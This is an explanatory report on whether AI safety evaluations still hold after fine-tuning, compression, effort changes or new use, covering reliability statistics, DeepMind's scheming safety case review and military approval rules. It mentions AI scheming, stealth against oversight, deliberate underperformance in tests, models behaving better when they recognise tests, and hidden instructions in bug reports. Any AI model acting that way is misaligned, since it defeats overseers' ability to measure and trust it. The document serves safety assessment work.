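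In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a less alarming pattern. They fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets, making five passes through each. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average than before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B was about where it had started, and Qwen3 4B had improved.

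Both of those models also appear in the table above, where they lost refusals in every case. Training length may explain part of the disagreement, since Seth and colleagues stopped after one round. The two teams also used different measures, which can disagree because a model can answer a harmful request without saying anything harmful. Some scores in the longer experiment were unreliable. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety questions with a single letter, and the AI judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

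Repeating the same training doesn't guarantee the same result either. Fraser and colleagues trained models five times on identical data, changing only the random seed, which controls chance events such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one version of a small Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. If a company retrains its model every month in the same way, last month's test is therefore only a rough guide to the new model.

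A mathematical guarantee could remove the need for some of these tests. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range of weights within which a model keeps a tested property, so an update inside the range needs no new test for that property. So far they have shown this on small tasks such as recognising images and classifying hate speech.

### Compression

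Developers compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the models cheaper to run. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original. It usually does nearly as well on ordinary tasks, and people often infer from this that it is just as safe.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether writing quality indicates safety in 51 versions of six small models, most of them compressed. In nine versions, writing quality stayed about the same or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used one of two popular 4-bit compression methods, AWQ and GPTQ. None of the copies at 8, 6 or 5 bits changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points, according to an AI judge.

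Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their compressed copies and preregistered its main tests. On 400 prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time and a 4-bit copy 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it became more reluctant without getting better at recognising harm. In a different test, a 4-bit copy of another model moved towards more harmful answers. None of the 8-bit copies shifted significantly.

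Kadadekar had also tested 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 3B, and the AWQ and GPTQ versions refused harmful requests 21 to 23 points less often than the original. Both the prompts and the compression methods differed from Kaya's, and Kaya found evidence that the method matters. In Kaya's tests, random errors as large as those from 4-bit rounding had almost no effect on average, and a copy made with another 4-bit method did not shift at all, so the particular rounding errors caused the change. A report that describes a model only as "4-bit" therefore omits information readers need to judge whether its results apply to another copy.

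Both studies used models with no more than about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in *QuantiBias* still refused about 98% of directly harmful requests when compressed to roughly one bit per weight. Ferrara describes the stereotypes in its written answers as a side effect of compression, but the evidence for this is weak. According to an independent AI judge, the rate of stereotyping was 23.8% at 4 bits and 26.6% at one bit, so most of it was already present in the 4-bit version.

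The evidence supports treating 8-bit compression of an approved model as a minor change that needs only a quick check. At 4 bits, developers should run each copy and its original on the same prompts and compare overall rates, because individual answers change easily. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes roughly cancelled out.

### More computing effort

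Extra computing effort often improves refusals, especially when a harmful purpose is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose purpose became clear only when a model combined fragments scattered through a text. The share of safe responses was 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. At low effort, the model usually combined the fragments but failed to recognise the result as harmful.

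More reasoning effort can also help a model resist pressure from its instructions. In a preliminary experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), an instruction to pursue profit shifted o4-mini's decisions by about 20 points at low and default effort but only 3 at high effort. Each condition had just ten trials, and models that had resisted the instruction in earlier tests resisted it at every effort level.

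More reasoning doesn't always bring more benefit. In *RT-Safe* (2026), agents move through simulated surroundings in real time, so thinking for longer delays their next action. One model's collision figure fell from 36.8 at low reasoning effort to 28.2 at medium, then rose to 31.5 at high, though the rise may be chance because each setting had only 36 routes. In Ferrara's experiments, reasoning before answering roughly halved Qwen's rate of stereotypes but didn't change Gemma's.

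The cautious setting for a test therefore depends on the risk. For dangerous abilities, it is usually the highest effort, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception in cybersecurity. A model can also lose some abilities at higher effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), one model solved 16 more questions overall at medium effort than at low, but failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort. For refusals, the lowest effort that users can select may be the riskiest, so a developer who tests only the highest effort could approve a model that is much easier to misuse at the lowest.

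## Calculating how much confidence a changed system inherits

Old test results usually provide some evidence about a changed system, though sometimes not much. Engineers who assess the software that shuts down nuclear reactors have tried to calculate how much confidence old results justify in a new version, because operators eventually replace that software and can't always test the replacement enough. The calculations need estimates that AI developers seldom have, but even rough guesses show how quickly confidence can fall after a change.

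### An unchanged system

Suppose a company gives an AI system 3,000 tasks and finds no failures. It can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%, because a system with that rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of passing every task. In general, when no test fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

To treat this as a probability, the company has to say what it believed before testing. The answer is almost the same if it started by considering every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). It also has to assume that the tasks resemble real use, the trials are independent, testers notice every failure and the system stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 answers can contain far less information than 2,000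 independent trials, for example if many depend on the same retrieved documents.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%. Passing all 5,000 would give more than 99% confidence in that claim.

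AI developers also report clean results, often without stating an upper limit on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an evaluation in which 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model produced no cases of one kind of misbehaviour. That result is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.11%. They also fine-tuned a model to avoid a security flaw in code. In 2,000 attempts, the flaw typically didn't appear either before or after the fine-tuning, and it took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that the fine-tuning had helped. So clean results for two versions of a model don't establish that the new one is no worse.

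### A new version that is probably no worse

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows what an assessor can conclude about a new system from beliefs about how good the old system was and how likely the new one is to be at least as good.

Suppose a company is 95% confident that its old system's failure rate is below 0.1%, and 90% confident that an updated version fails no more often than the old one. If both claims are true, the new version's failure rate is also below 0.1%. The chance that at least one claim is false is highest if the two claims are never false together, and it is then 5% plus 10%, or 15%. The company can therefore be at least 85% confident that the new version's failure rate is below 0.1%.

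The true confidence may be higher, because a slightly worse version could still be below 0.1%. But more evidence about the old version would barely raise the guaranteed confidence in the new one. Even if the company had tested the old version ten million times, that guarantee could not exceed 90%.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the new version is if it falls in the other 15%. If it failed on every task in that case, the company would have to expect an average failure rate of about 15%, which is 150 times the original limit.

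### Decay along a chain of versions

Each further update adds another doubt. With an initial confidence of 95%, and 90% confidence that each of five updates made nothing worse, the final confidence is guaranteed to be at least 45% (95% minus five times 10%). If the doubts are independent, it is about 56% (0.95 × 0.9^5).

Doubts lower the guarantee less when they overlap. If all five come from the same source, such as a possible flaw in the company's test for comparing versions, either all five comparisons are sound or none is, and the guarantee stays at 85% or more. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives a similar example, with illustrative numbers, in which a care robot's three layers of safeguards work with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. The chance that all three work is at least 77% if the doubts add up, about 79% if they are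 independent and about 83% with the overlap in the example.

A company can avoid most of this decay by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested, as Google's framework requires for Gemini. In the example, comparing the fifth update directly with the original gives a better guarantee than the chain if the company is more than 50% confident in that direct comparison.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest using such calculations to identify the assumptions behind an optimistic claim. To keep 90% confidence after five updates, a company would need to be 99% sure each time that the update had made nothing worse.

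It is hard to quantify confidence that a change has not made a system worse. In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had done so. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, recommend looking at how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. That record is discouraging for some AI changes. Seth and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced refusals of harmful requests in 15 of 16 cases, so 90% confidence in a fine-tuned model would be unjustified without new tests.

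A newer model can also fail on cases that the older one handled correctly. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini as a judge of search results and, with one prompt, misjudged 28% of the results that GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly.

### What fresh tests restore

New tests quickly rule out the worst possibilities. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues assume 99% confidence that the old failure rate was below 0.1% and 90% confidence that the new system is no worse. Before any new tests, the worst-case average failure rate is 11%. Ten tests without a failure reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1%.

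After that, further tests add no confidence. The assessor has claimed only that the old rate was no higher than 0.1%, so a cautious reader must allow for the possibility that it was exactly 0.1% and that the new system is no better. Littlewood and colleagues can get below this floor by adding more detailed beliefs about the old system, such as a probability that it has no faults at all. Believing that a system might have no faults may be realistic for simple reactor software, but it is not plausible for a language model.

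Restoring 95% confidence takes more clean tests than ruling out disaster. The table shows roughly how many clean tests the company would need to support three weaker claims. The middle columns assume the worst case consistent with the inherited confidence in the 0.1% limit, and the last column uses the standard calculation for a system with no history.

| Claim about the failure rate | After one update (85% inherited) | After five updates (45% inherited) | No inherited evidence |
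|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | 1,200 | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| Below 0.5% | 300 | 780 | 600 |
| Below 1% | 130 | 350 | 300 |

After one update, the old evidence saves between a fifth and a little over half of the tests. After five, the company would do better to ignore it and start again, even though it still gives 45% confidence. Starting again uses a uniform prior, which spreads the doubt over all failure rates, and a few dozen clean tests rule out most of them. In the worst case assumed for the old evidence, all the remaining doubt is placed just above the limit, where tests can hardly detect it.

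For the same reason, the company can't use the inherited 85% to regain 95% confidence in the original 0.1% limit. The remaining doubt might be that the true rate is 0.1001%, which no feasible test could distinguish from 0.1%. The company would have to run another 3,000 tests and use the standard calculation again.

If a company takes everything it believes about the old version's failure rate as its starting belief about the new one, its estimate will be optimistic once clean tests of the new version come in. Littlewood and colleagues show that this happens even when the company is certain that the new version is no worse. In one of their examples, the cautious estimate after 100,000 clean tests is 2.6 failures per 100,000 tasks, while reusing the old belief would give about 0.9.

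### A new mix of tasks

A company can also keep the system and change what people use it for. Suppose that 90% of the tested tasks are chat, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 10% are agent tasks, with a failure rate of 2%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. If customers then use the system for agent tasks 80% of the time, the overall rate rises to 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 2%, or 1.62%. The system fails more than five times as often overall, even though its failure rate on each kind of task is unchanged.

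The company could calculate this because it knew the failure rate for each kind of task. If it knows only the overall rate, it can still work out an upper limit. The new overall rate is the sum, over all tasks, of each task's new share multiplied by its failure rate. Each new share equals the old share multiplied by some ratio, which is 8 for agent tasks (from 10% to 80%) and about 0.2 for chat. Replacing every ratio with the largest one can only increase the sum, so:

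new rate ≤ old rate × largest ratio of new share to old share

Here the limit is 0.29% × 8, or 2.32%. The true rate would be that high only if agent tasks had caused all the earlier failures.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive the same multiplier for systems that have passed every test. If 300 of the company's 3,000 clean tests were agent tasks, the shift to 80% agent use raises the 95% limit from 0.1% to 0.8%. The company would get the same limit from only 375 clean tests in the new mix, 300 on agent tasks and 75 on chat tasks.

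The limit can rise much more when a rare task turns out to be more common than expected. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, 6 of 3,000 tests cover a kind of task that makes up 0.2% of expected use. If its real share turns out to be 10.2%, the multiplier is 51 and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 5% (4% by an exact calculation). With just 300 extra tests of that task, the limit rises only to about 0.22%. With 300 extra tests of each of the five tasks in the example, the limit stays at 0.1% even if any one task's share rises by 10 percentage points.

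The company may also change the version and the use together. If it has 85% confidence that the new version's failure rate would be below 0.1% on the old mix of tasks, it has at least 85% confidence that the rate would be below 0.8% on the new mix. Both the confidence and the limit have worsened, so quoting only one would understate the change.

The bound fails for a task that was absent from the tests, because its share of the tests is zero and the ratio of its new share to its old one is infinite. If such a task makes up 5% of the new use, it could add up to 5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the old results can't rule that out. As Zhao points out, reweighting the old results can't replace missing observations.

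The calculation also assumes that the failure rate for each kind of task stays the same. A new scaffold or a shift in how people phrase requests can change that rate. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which one model's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. "Chat" may therefore be too broad a category if the testers and the customers write very differently.

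Sometimes people cannot divide a system's use into neat categories but still have reason to believe that the new setting is no harder than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues say that their result for a replaced system also applies here, and cite the reused Ariane guidance unit as a case where this belief was wrong. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult conditions make up 9% of situations in summer and 14% in winter. Under that assumption, a thousand clean winter situations provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones, and further winter driving adds little.

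### Failures that the numbers miss

All these calculations assume that failures are accidents that happen at a steady rate, but attackers choose their requests deliberately. A phrase that gets past a chatbot's safeguards might turn up once in a million ordinary conversations, yet anyone who discovers it can use it every time and post it online. The share of conversations that contain it then depends on how many people want to use it, and no one can learn that from an earlier sample of customers. Zhao therefore recommends separate adversarial tests and a separate argument about security.

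A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them causes a more basic problem. The bound for a new mix of tasks must then treat all real use, 100% of the new mix, as a task that was absent from the tests. Running 30,000 tests instead of 3,000 would not help if the model recognised all of them.

Very rare failures can matter most when the harm is catastrophic. A 0.1% failure rate may be fine when the failures are clumsy emails, but at that rate a system that handles a million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. A wrong date and a deleted medical record also count equally in an average failure rate, unless the assessor sets separate limits.

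Reichherzer and colleagues have found a way to estimate the rates of some rare failures with fewer attempts. They use the difference between a model before and after safety fine-tuning to make the unwanted behaviour more common, measure how often it occurs, and calculate the original rate from that. In 37 of 41 cases, their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled attempts, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. The method could help developers compare two versions when neither has failed in testing. But it requires access to both models' word probabilities and a precise definition of the failure, so it can't find a danger that nobody has thought of.

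### How far assessors should trust old evidence

Some safety standards avoid the problem by rejecting evidence gathered before a system was changed. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a good record in use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict. A small change only occasionally ruins a system's reliability, so the earlier record should still provide some confidence.

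Their own results show that it is hard to say how much confidence the new system inherits. Beyond a certain point, more clean tests of the old system can reduce the guaranteed confidence in the new one. In the worst case, all the doubt concerns a situation in which the old system was almost perfect and the new one just misses its target, and each clean test makes that situation more credible. Assessors can avoid this problem only if they have evidence against that situation, such as knowledge of exactly what changed.

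Others distrust the statistics more generally. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a guidance document that refuses to cover methods for predicting how reliable software is from how developers built it, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". That criticism applies to the guess that a new version is no worse than the old one, if it rests only on how carefully the developer made the new version. It doesn't apply directly to counting failures in realistic tests.

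A few researchers have adapted these methods to language models since 2025. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights a model's results by how often users bring it each kind of task, and calculates a range of failure rates instead of a single figure. In the paper's evaluation, according to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

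*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two successive versions respond differently to the same request, for example when one answers and the other refuses. This could replace some of the guesswork about whether an update made things worse. If both versions succeed or both fail on all but 0.2% of requests, the new failure rate can't exceed the old one by more than 0.2 percentage points. However, the measure compares only the type of response, so it would miss a correct answer that became a wrong one.

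Like Srivastava's scheme for expiring evidence, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes discarding only the evidence that a change affects. After a material change, developers need new evidence about the model's outputs, but they can often reuse the task definitions and scoring procedures. They could then retest with less work and would not have to assume that the new version is no worse.

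Zhao proposes that each reliability claim should name the users, the version, the kind of failure and the changes that would require a new assessment. In an invented example, a company will accept a customer-service system only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations go seriously wrong. The rate estimated from tests is 1.8%, but the 95% upper limit is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the system yet, even though it may well be good enough. Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated the whole approach.

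Agents are still the hardest case. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier tasks. An email assistant that remembers last week's messages breaks that assumption, and one mistake can then lead to another.

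## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and what a statement of scope must contain

Calculating how much confidence in an approved system carries over to a changed one requires knowing what the original approval covered. Developers often leave this vague, even when the rest of their reasoning is careful. One example is a May 2025 safety case by Google DeepMind researchers about scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

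In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming. They reasoned that this would require both stealth, the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, and situational awareness, knowledge of what the model is and how people are using it. They then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, so they did not have to prove that its goals were good, which is much harder.

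### What the reviewers could not pin down

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in all. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, though Phuong clarified the main claim before they started and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The main text of the review records no rebuttal.

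The reviewers praised much of the work, including its clear main claim, its thoughtful tests and the decision to release those tests for others to use. They found it unusually open about its structure and some of the objections to it, compared with most public arguments for deploying advanced models. That openness also made it easier to criticise. They said that the gaps they found reflected the state of the whole field.

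Many of those gaps concerned scope. The reviewers could not tell which decision the safety case was supposed to support. Google had cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in a later edition of its safety framework the company described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes, from justifying the release to preventing regulation. The purpose affects how harshly to judge the rest of the case, because an argument for deploying a model needs a precise scope, which a research paper illustrating a method can do without. Barrett and colleagues applied the stricter standard, so some of their criticism may be unfair if Google DeepMind meant the case only as research.

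The reviewers also couldn't tell what "model" meant. The main claim was a template, in which even a misaligned "AI model X in deployment Y" would be unable to do severe harm. X could have meant the weights alone, or the weights with a scaffold, long-term memory, tools and filters. So the reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic deployment inside the company, with 11 components, including the scaffold, the memory, the logs and the people who check the work. By their account, Google DeepMind had tested only one of the 11, the language model itself.

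The missing components are especially important for situational awareness. A model without them may be unable to work out who is running it or what it has access to. A system prompt can include this information, and a memory can let the model learn more over several weeks. A deployed agent could therefore have an ability that the same model lacked in the tests.

Y was no clearer. Google DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers did not know which teams would have the model, what they would use it for or who would oversee it.

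The claim also didn't specify which harms it covered. The diagram of the argument referred to severe harm of any kind, while the text mostly discussed severe harm through scheming. Readers couldn't tell whether the case covered honest mistakes, or a person misusing a model that was also scheming. The case didn't define "severe" either. Another Google DeepMind paper had described severe harm as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact level for society to decide. The reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

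Google DeepMind gave the case a time limit, expecting the argument to hold for "immediate successors" within four months. Counted from publication, that period ended in September 2025, two months before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so under that limit the argument did not extend to Gemini 3. Few AI approvals include even a limit like this, but the reviewers called it informal, because Google DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable, and a model could improve suddenly within the four months.

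The reviewers' more basic worry was that ordinary product work brings each new model closer to the limits of the safety argument. Customers want models that plan well, understand their surroundings and can guess what people are thinking, so Google is trying to improve several of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. Google's safety buffer is supposed to allow for such progress, but the reviewers wanted the case itself to state what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

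A short time limit also leaves little time for outside review. If the reviewers had started on the day of publication and worked at the same pace, they would have finished one month before the four-month limit expired. Their review came out in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case. That was too late to inform decisions about Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the review can improve the next safety case.

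They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the relevant abilities on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. Google DeepMind could have made a stronger case, without new experiments, by limiting the scope of its claim to those tasks.

### Context, assumptions and operating conditions

Engineers in other fields have standard ways to write limits into a safety argument. Many draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which Habli and colleagues also use for AI. The diagram has a main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. Context entries and assumptions attach to the side of a claim. A context entry specifies what the claim is about, such as the version, the users and the meaning of important words. An assumption is a statement the claim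 depends on but the argument doesn't prove. Both normally apply to everything beneath the claim as well.

Suppose the company with the email assistant claims that the assistant won't send private data to strangers. The context would include the model version and its permission to send emails. One assumption might be that the email provider blocks messages with forged senders. If the company changes the permissions, it needs a new argument, because the old one was about a different product. If it discovers that forged messages are getting through, the claim may have been wrong from the start, even though the product is the same.

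Google DeepMind's case could have used both context and assumption entries. The context needed to define "internal deployment" and "severe harm". The reviewers also found no proof that the model hadn't underperformed on purpose in the tests. Google DeepMind could have listed as an assumption that it hadn't, so that readers would see how much depended on this.

A diagram is useful only if people consult it after launch. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can become mere paperwork, a problem investigators highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge that critics have found little solid evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

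Makers of automated vehicles have an advantage here, because a vehicle can check some of its own limits while it drives. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed the automation to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi company might allow its cars only on mapped streets in one city, below 45 miles per hour and never in snow. If snow starts to fall during a trip, a driverless car has to find a safe place to stop, without anyone having to remember the snow limit in the safety report.

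Some limits on a language model could work the same way. Before starting an agent, software can check the date, the user's account and the list of connected tools, and refuse to start it if any is wrong. But snow is much easier to detect than the purpose of a conversation. If a hospital approves a chatbot for general health questions and a nurse starts using its answers to set doses, the questions may look much the same as before.

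### The Pentagon's list of changes that end an approval

The US military has a written list of changes that can put a new version of a weapon outside an earlier approval. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field it. A modified version needs new approvals at both stages if it differs substantially from the approved weapon in any of these respects:

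- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which it will operate
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that adversaries are likely to use.

The item on countermeasures is unusual because it concerns what other people do. A new version of a drone with the same software, mission and targets could need another review because enemies have learned to fool its cameras. AI developers could copy this item, since attackers also keep finding new ways around a chatbot's safeguards. However, the directive's list applies only to modified versions. If the enemy adapts and the weapon stays the same, the military has to rely on monitoring to learn when to test again.

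Smaller changes don't need new approvals, but they still need tests. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the Department of Defense requires appropriate testing of any further change to check that critical safety features haven't got worse. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, testers may have to study how it behaves in that state, and some changes may require retesting the whole system. An AI developer could sensibly do the same, running a short test after every change and saving the full review for changes on a list.

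"Substantially" is the weakest word in the clause. A difference counts if it is large enough "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved", but the directive prescribes no form for recording that scope. The service that wants the weapon is the first to judge whether a difference is that large. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when asked. The directive calls for a written record when officials decide that a weapon belongs to an exempt category, but does not explicitly call for one when they decide that an old approval covers a new version, a decision that is at least as easy to get wrong.

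Some weapons may avoid the senior review because of how people operate them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that certain weapons can work fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Their exemption therefore depends on operators following that doctrine and policy. To address this, the directive requires commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption.

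The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules, so those appear to stay in force. That seems right, because in an emergency it is safer to skip the review's three signatures than to skip the tests.

The list comes from the January 2023 edition, the latest according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 7 June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that a presidential memorandum had ordered an update, and according to Just Security the Pentagon had 90 days to complete it. Anyone citing the list should check for a newer edition.

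Congress may also make the review process harder to change. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that the weapons work as expected. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without the staff to test changes, even if they are well listed.

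### Indicators that reopen a claim

A list of changes also depends on somebody noticing when one happens. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed linking each claim in a safety case to indicators, an idea they took from a safety standard for automated vehicles. When an indicator passes its limit, software flags the claim and the conclusions that depend on it, and people then have to repair the argument or withdraw it. The paper illustrates this with a safety case about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

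Suppose a developer claims that a model can't break into a company's network by itself, because it solves at most 10% of a set of hacking challenges. Engineers then build a new scaffold, and the score rises to 25%. The software reopens the claim about networks, along with the conclusion that the model needs no extra cyber safeguards. It doesn't reopen a separate claim about biological weapons, because that claim doesn't depend on the hacking score.

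Srivastava's scheme cancels evidence when something the evidence depends on changes, but it works only for changes that people know about. An indicator can reveal a problem even when nobody knows the cause, particularly if it measures behaviour in real use, so the two ideas would work well together.

Somebody has to choose indicators in advance, so they can miss a danger nobody thought to measure. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that the original argument may be wrong, and frequent updates won't necessarily fix it. A developer under pressure could also raise an indicator's limit to avoid reopening a claim, so changing a limit should need the same sign-off as changing the product.

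### A boundary statement for a coding agent

Barrett and colleagues want developers to say how long a safety case lasts, which version and setting it covers, and which changes would invalidate it. The statement below does this for a fictional payroll company's coding agent, which reads bug reports and proposes fixes. The company tested the agent on 600 tasks, and it never changed a file outside the project it was working on. If those tasks resemble real work, the company can be 95% confident that the agent will change files outside its project in fewer than 0.5% of tasks.

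| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may propose fixes to the company's software from 1 December 2026. |
| Claim | It changes files outside its assigned project in fewer than 0.5% of tasks. |
| Configuration | Model snapshot of 2 November 2026; system prompt 14; scaffold 3.2; medium effort; no memory between tasks; tools for reading files, editing them and running tests, in a sandbox without internet access |
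| Use | Fixing reported bugs in 12 internal projects |
| Users | The 40 developers on the payroll team |
| Excluded uses | Work on login or payment code; access to customers' data; releasing software |
| Assumptions | Only staff write bug reports. The sandbox blocks internet access. A developer reads every fix before accepting it. The agent behaves the same way in tests and in real work. |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
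| Change allowed after a short check | A security patch to the sandbox, if the agent passes 50 standard tasks and the sandbox still blocks internet access |
| Events that void the approval | Any other change to the configuration, use or users; a false assumption; a confirmed change to a file outside the assigned project; a newly published attack that works on this model or scaffold |
| Person responsible | The head of security, who can suspend the agent at any time and does not report to the payroll team |

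The claim is deliberately narrow and doesn't cover whether the fixes are any good, which is for the developers to judge. The expiry date is somewhat arbitrary, but it means someone has to recheck the claim even if nothing seems to have happened.

Voiding the approval after one stray change is stricter than the claim requires, because one in several thousand real tasks would be consistent with a rate below 0.5%. The company may still want to find out why the change happened before letting the agent continue.

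Barrett and colleagues recommend listing the organisation, rather than named employees, as the author of a safety case used for a deployment decision, because the organisation takes responsibility for the release. That is fair to the employees, but somebody still has to notice a change and act on it, and that person's own deadlines shouldn't depend on the agent.

Three changes show how well the statement works.

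If the maker of the sandbox software releases a patch for a serious flaw, installing it changes the configuration. The statement allows this change after a short check, so the company can install the patch the same day instead of repeating all 600 tasks first. The exception shouldn't extend to the system prompt, because Wiedmann and colleagues found that a few paragraphs of instructions can change an agent's results a lot.

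In January, the company starts sending customers' bug reports straight to the agent. The model, prompt, scaffold and tools are the same, and the same developers use the agent on the same 12 projects. But the assumption that only staff write bug reports is now false. A stranger could hide instructions in a report, and none of the 600 tasks tested for that. If the statement had listed only the configuration, the approval would still seem to apply.

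The approval therefore lapses, but some of the evidence still applies. The company can reuse its test results on whether the sandbox blocks the internet, because they don't depend on who wrote the bug report. It needs new tests with hostile reports, because the 0.5% figure doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

**Developers who stop reading.** By February, the agent has produced hundreds of good fixes, and busy developers have begun to accept them after a glance. Another assumption is now false, so on paper the approval has ended. The statement fails this test because the head of security has no way of knowing that the assumption is false, and the agent keeps running.

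An indicator would repair it. Once a week, the company could plant a fix with a known mistake among the real ones, see whether the developer catches it, and remove it before release. If developers missed two in a month, the head of security would suspend the agent. The company could also check the sandbox by regularly trying to reach the internet from inside it. The company has no equally simple check for the assumption that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real work, which is a good reason to keep that assumption in the statement, where the head of security will see it at every renewal.

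## Linking the model that was tested to the model in service

The statement for the payroll company's coding agent lists a model snapshot of 2 November 2026. That entry is useful only if the agent keeps running on that snapshot and the company can tell when it doesn't. A company that runs its own copy of a model can check the file. Most companies send requests to a provider's API, the interface their software uses to reach a model on someone else's servers, and have to trust the provider about which model processes them.

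### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name, such as gpt-5, that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. Aliases let customers get improvements without editing their software, but a customer who tests a model through an alias may be using a different model within days.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of deepseek-chat, a model name that the Chinese company DeepSeek has offered since May 2024. DeepSeek changed the model behind that name through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A business that tested deepseek-chat once and cited the result for a year would have been describing a model that DeepSeek had since replaced several times.

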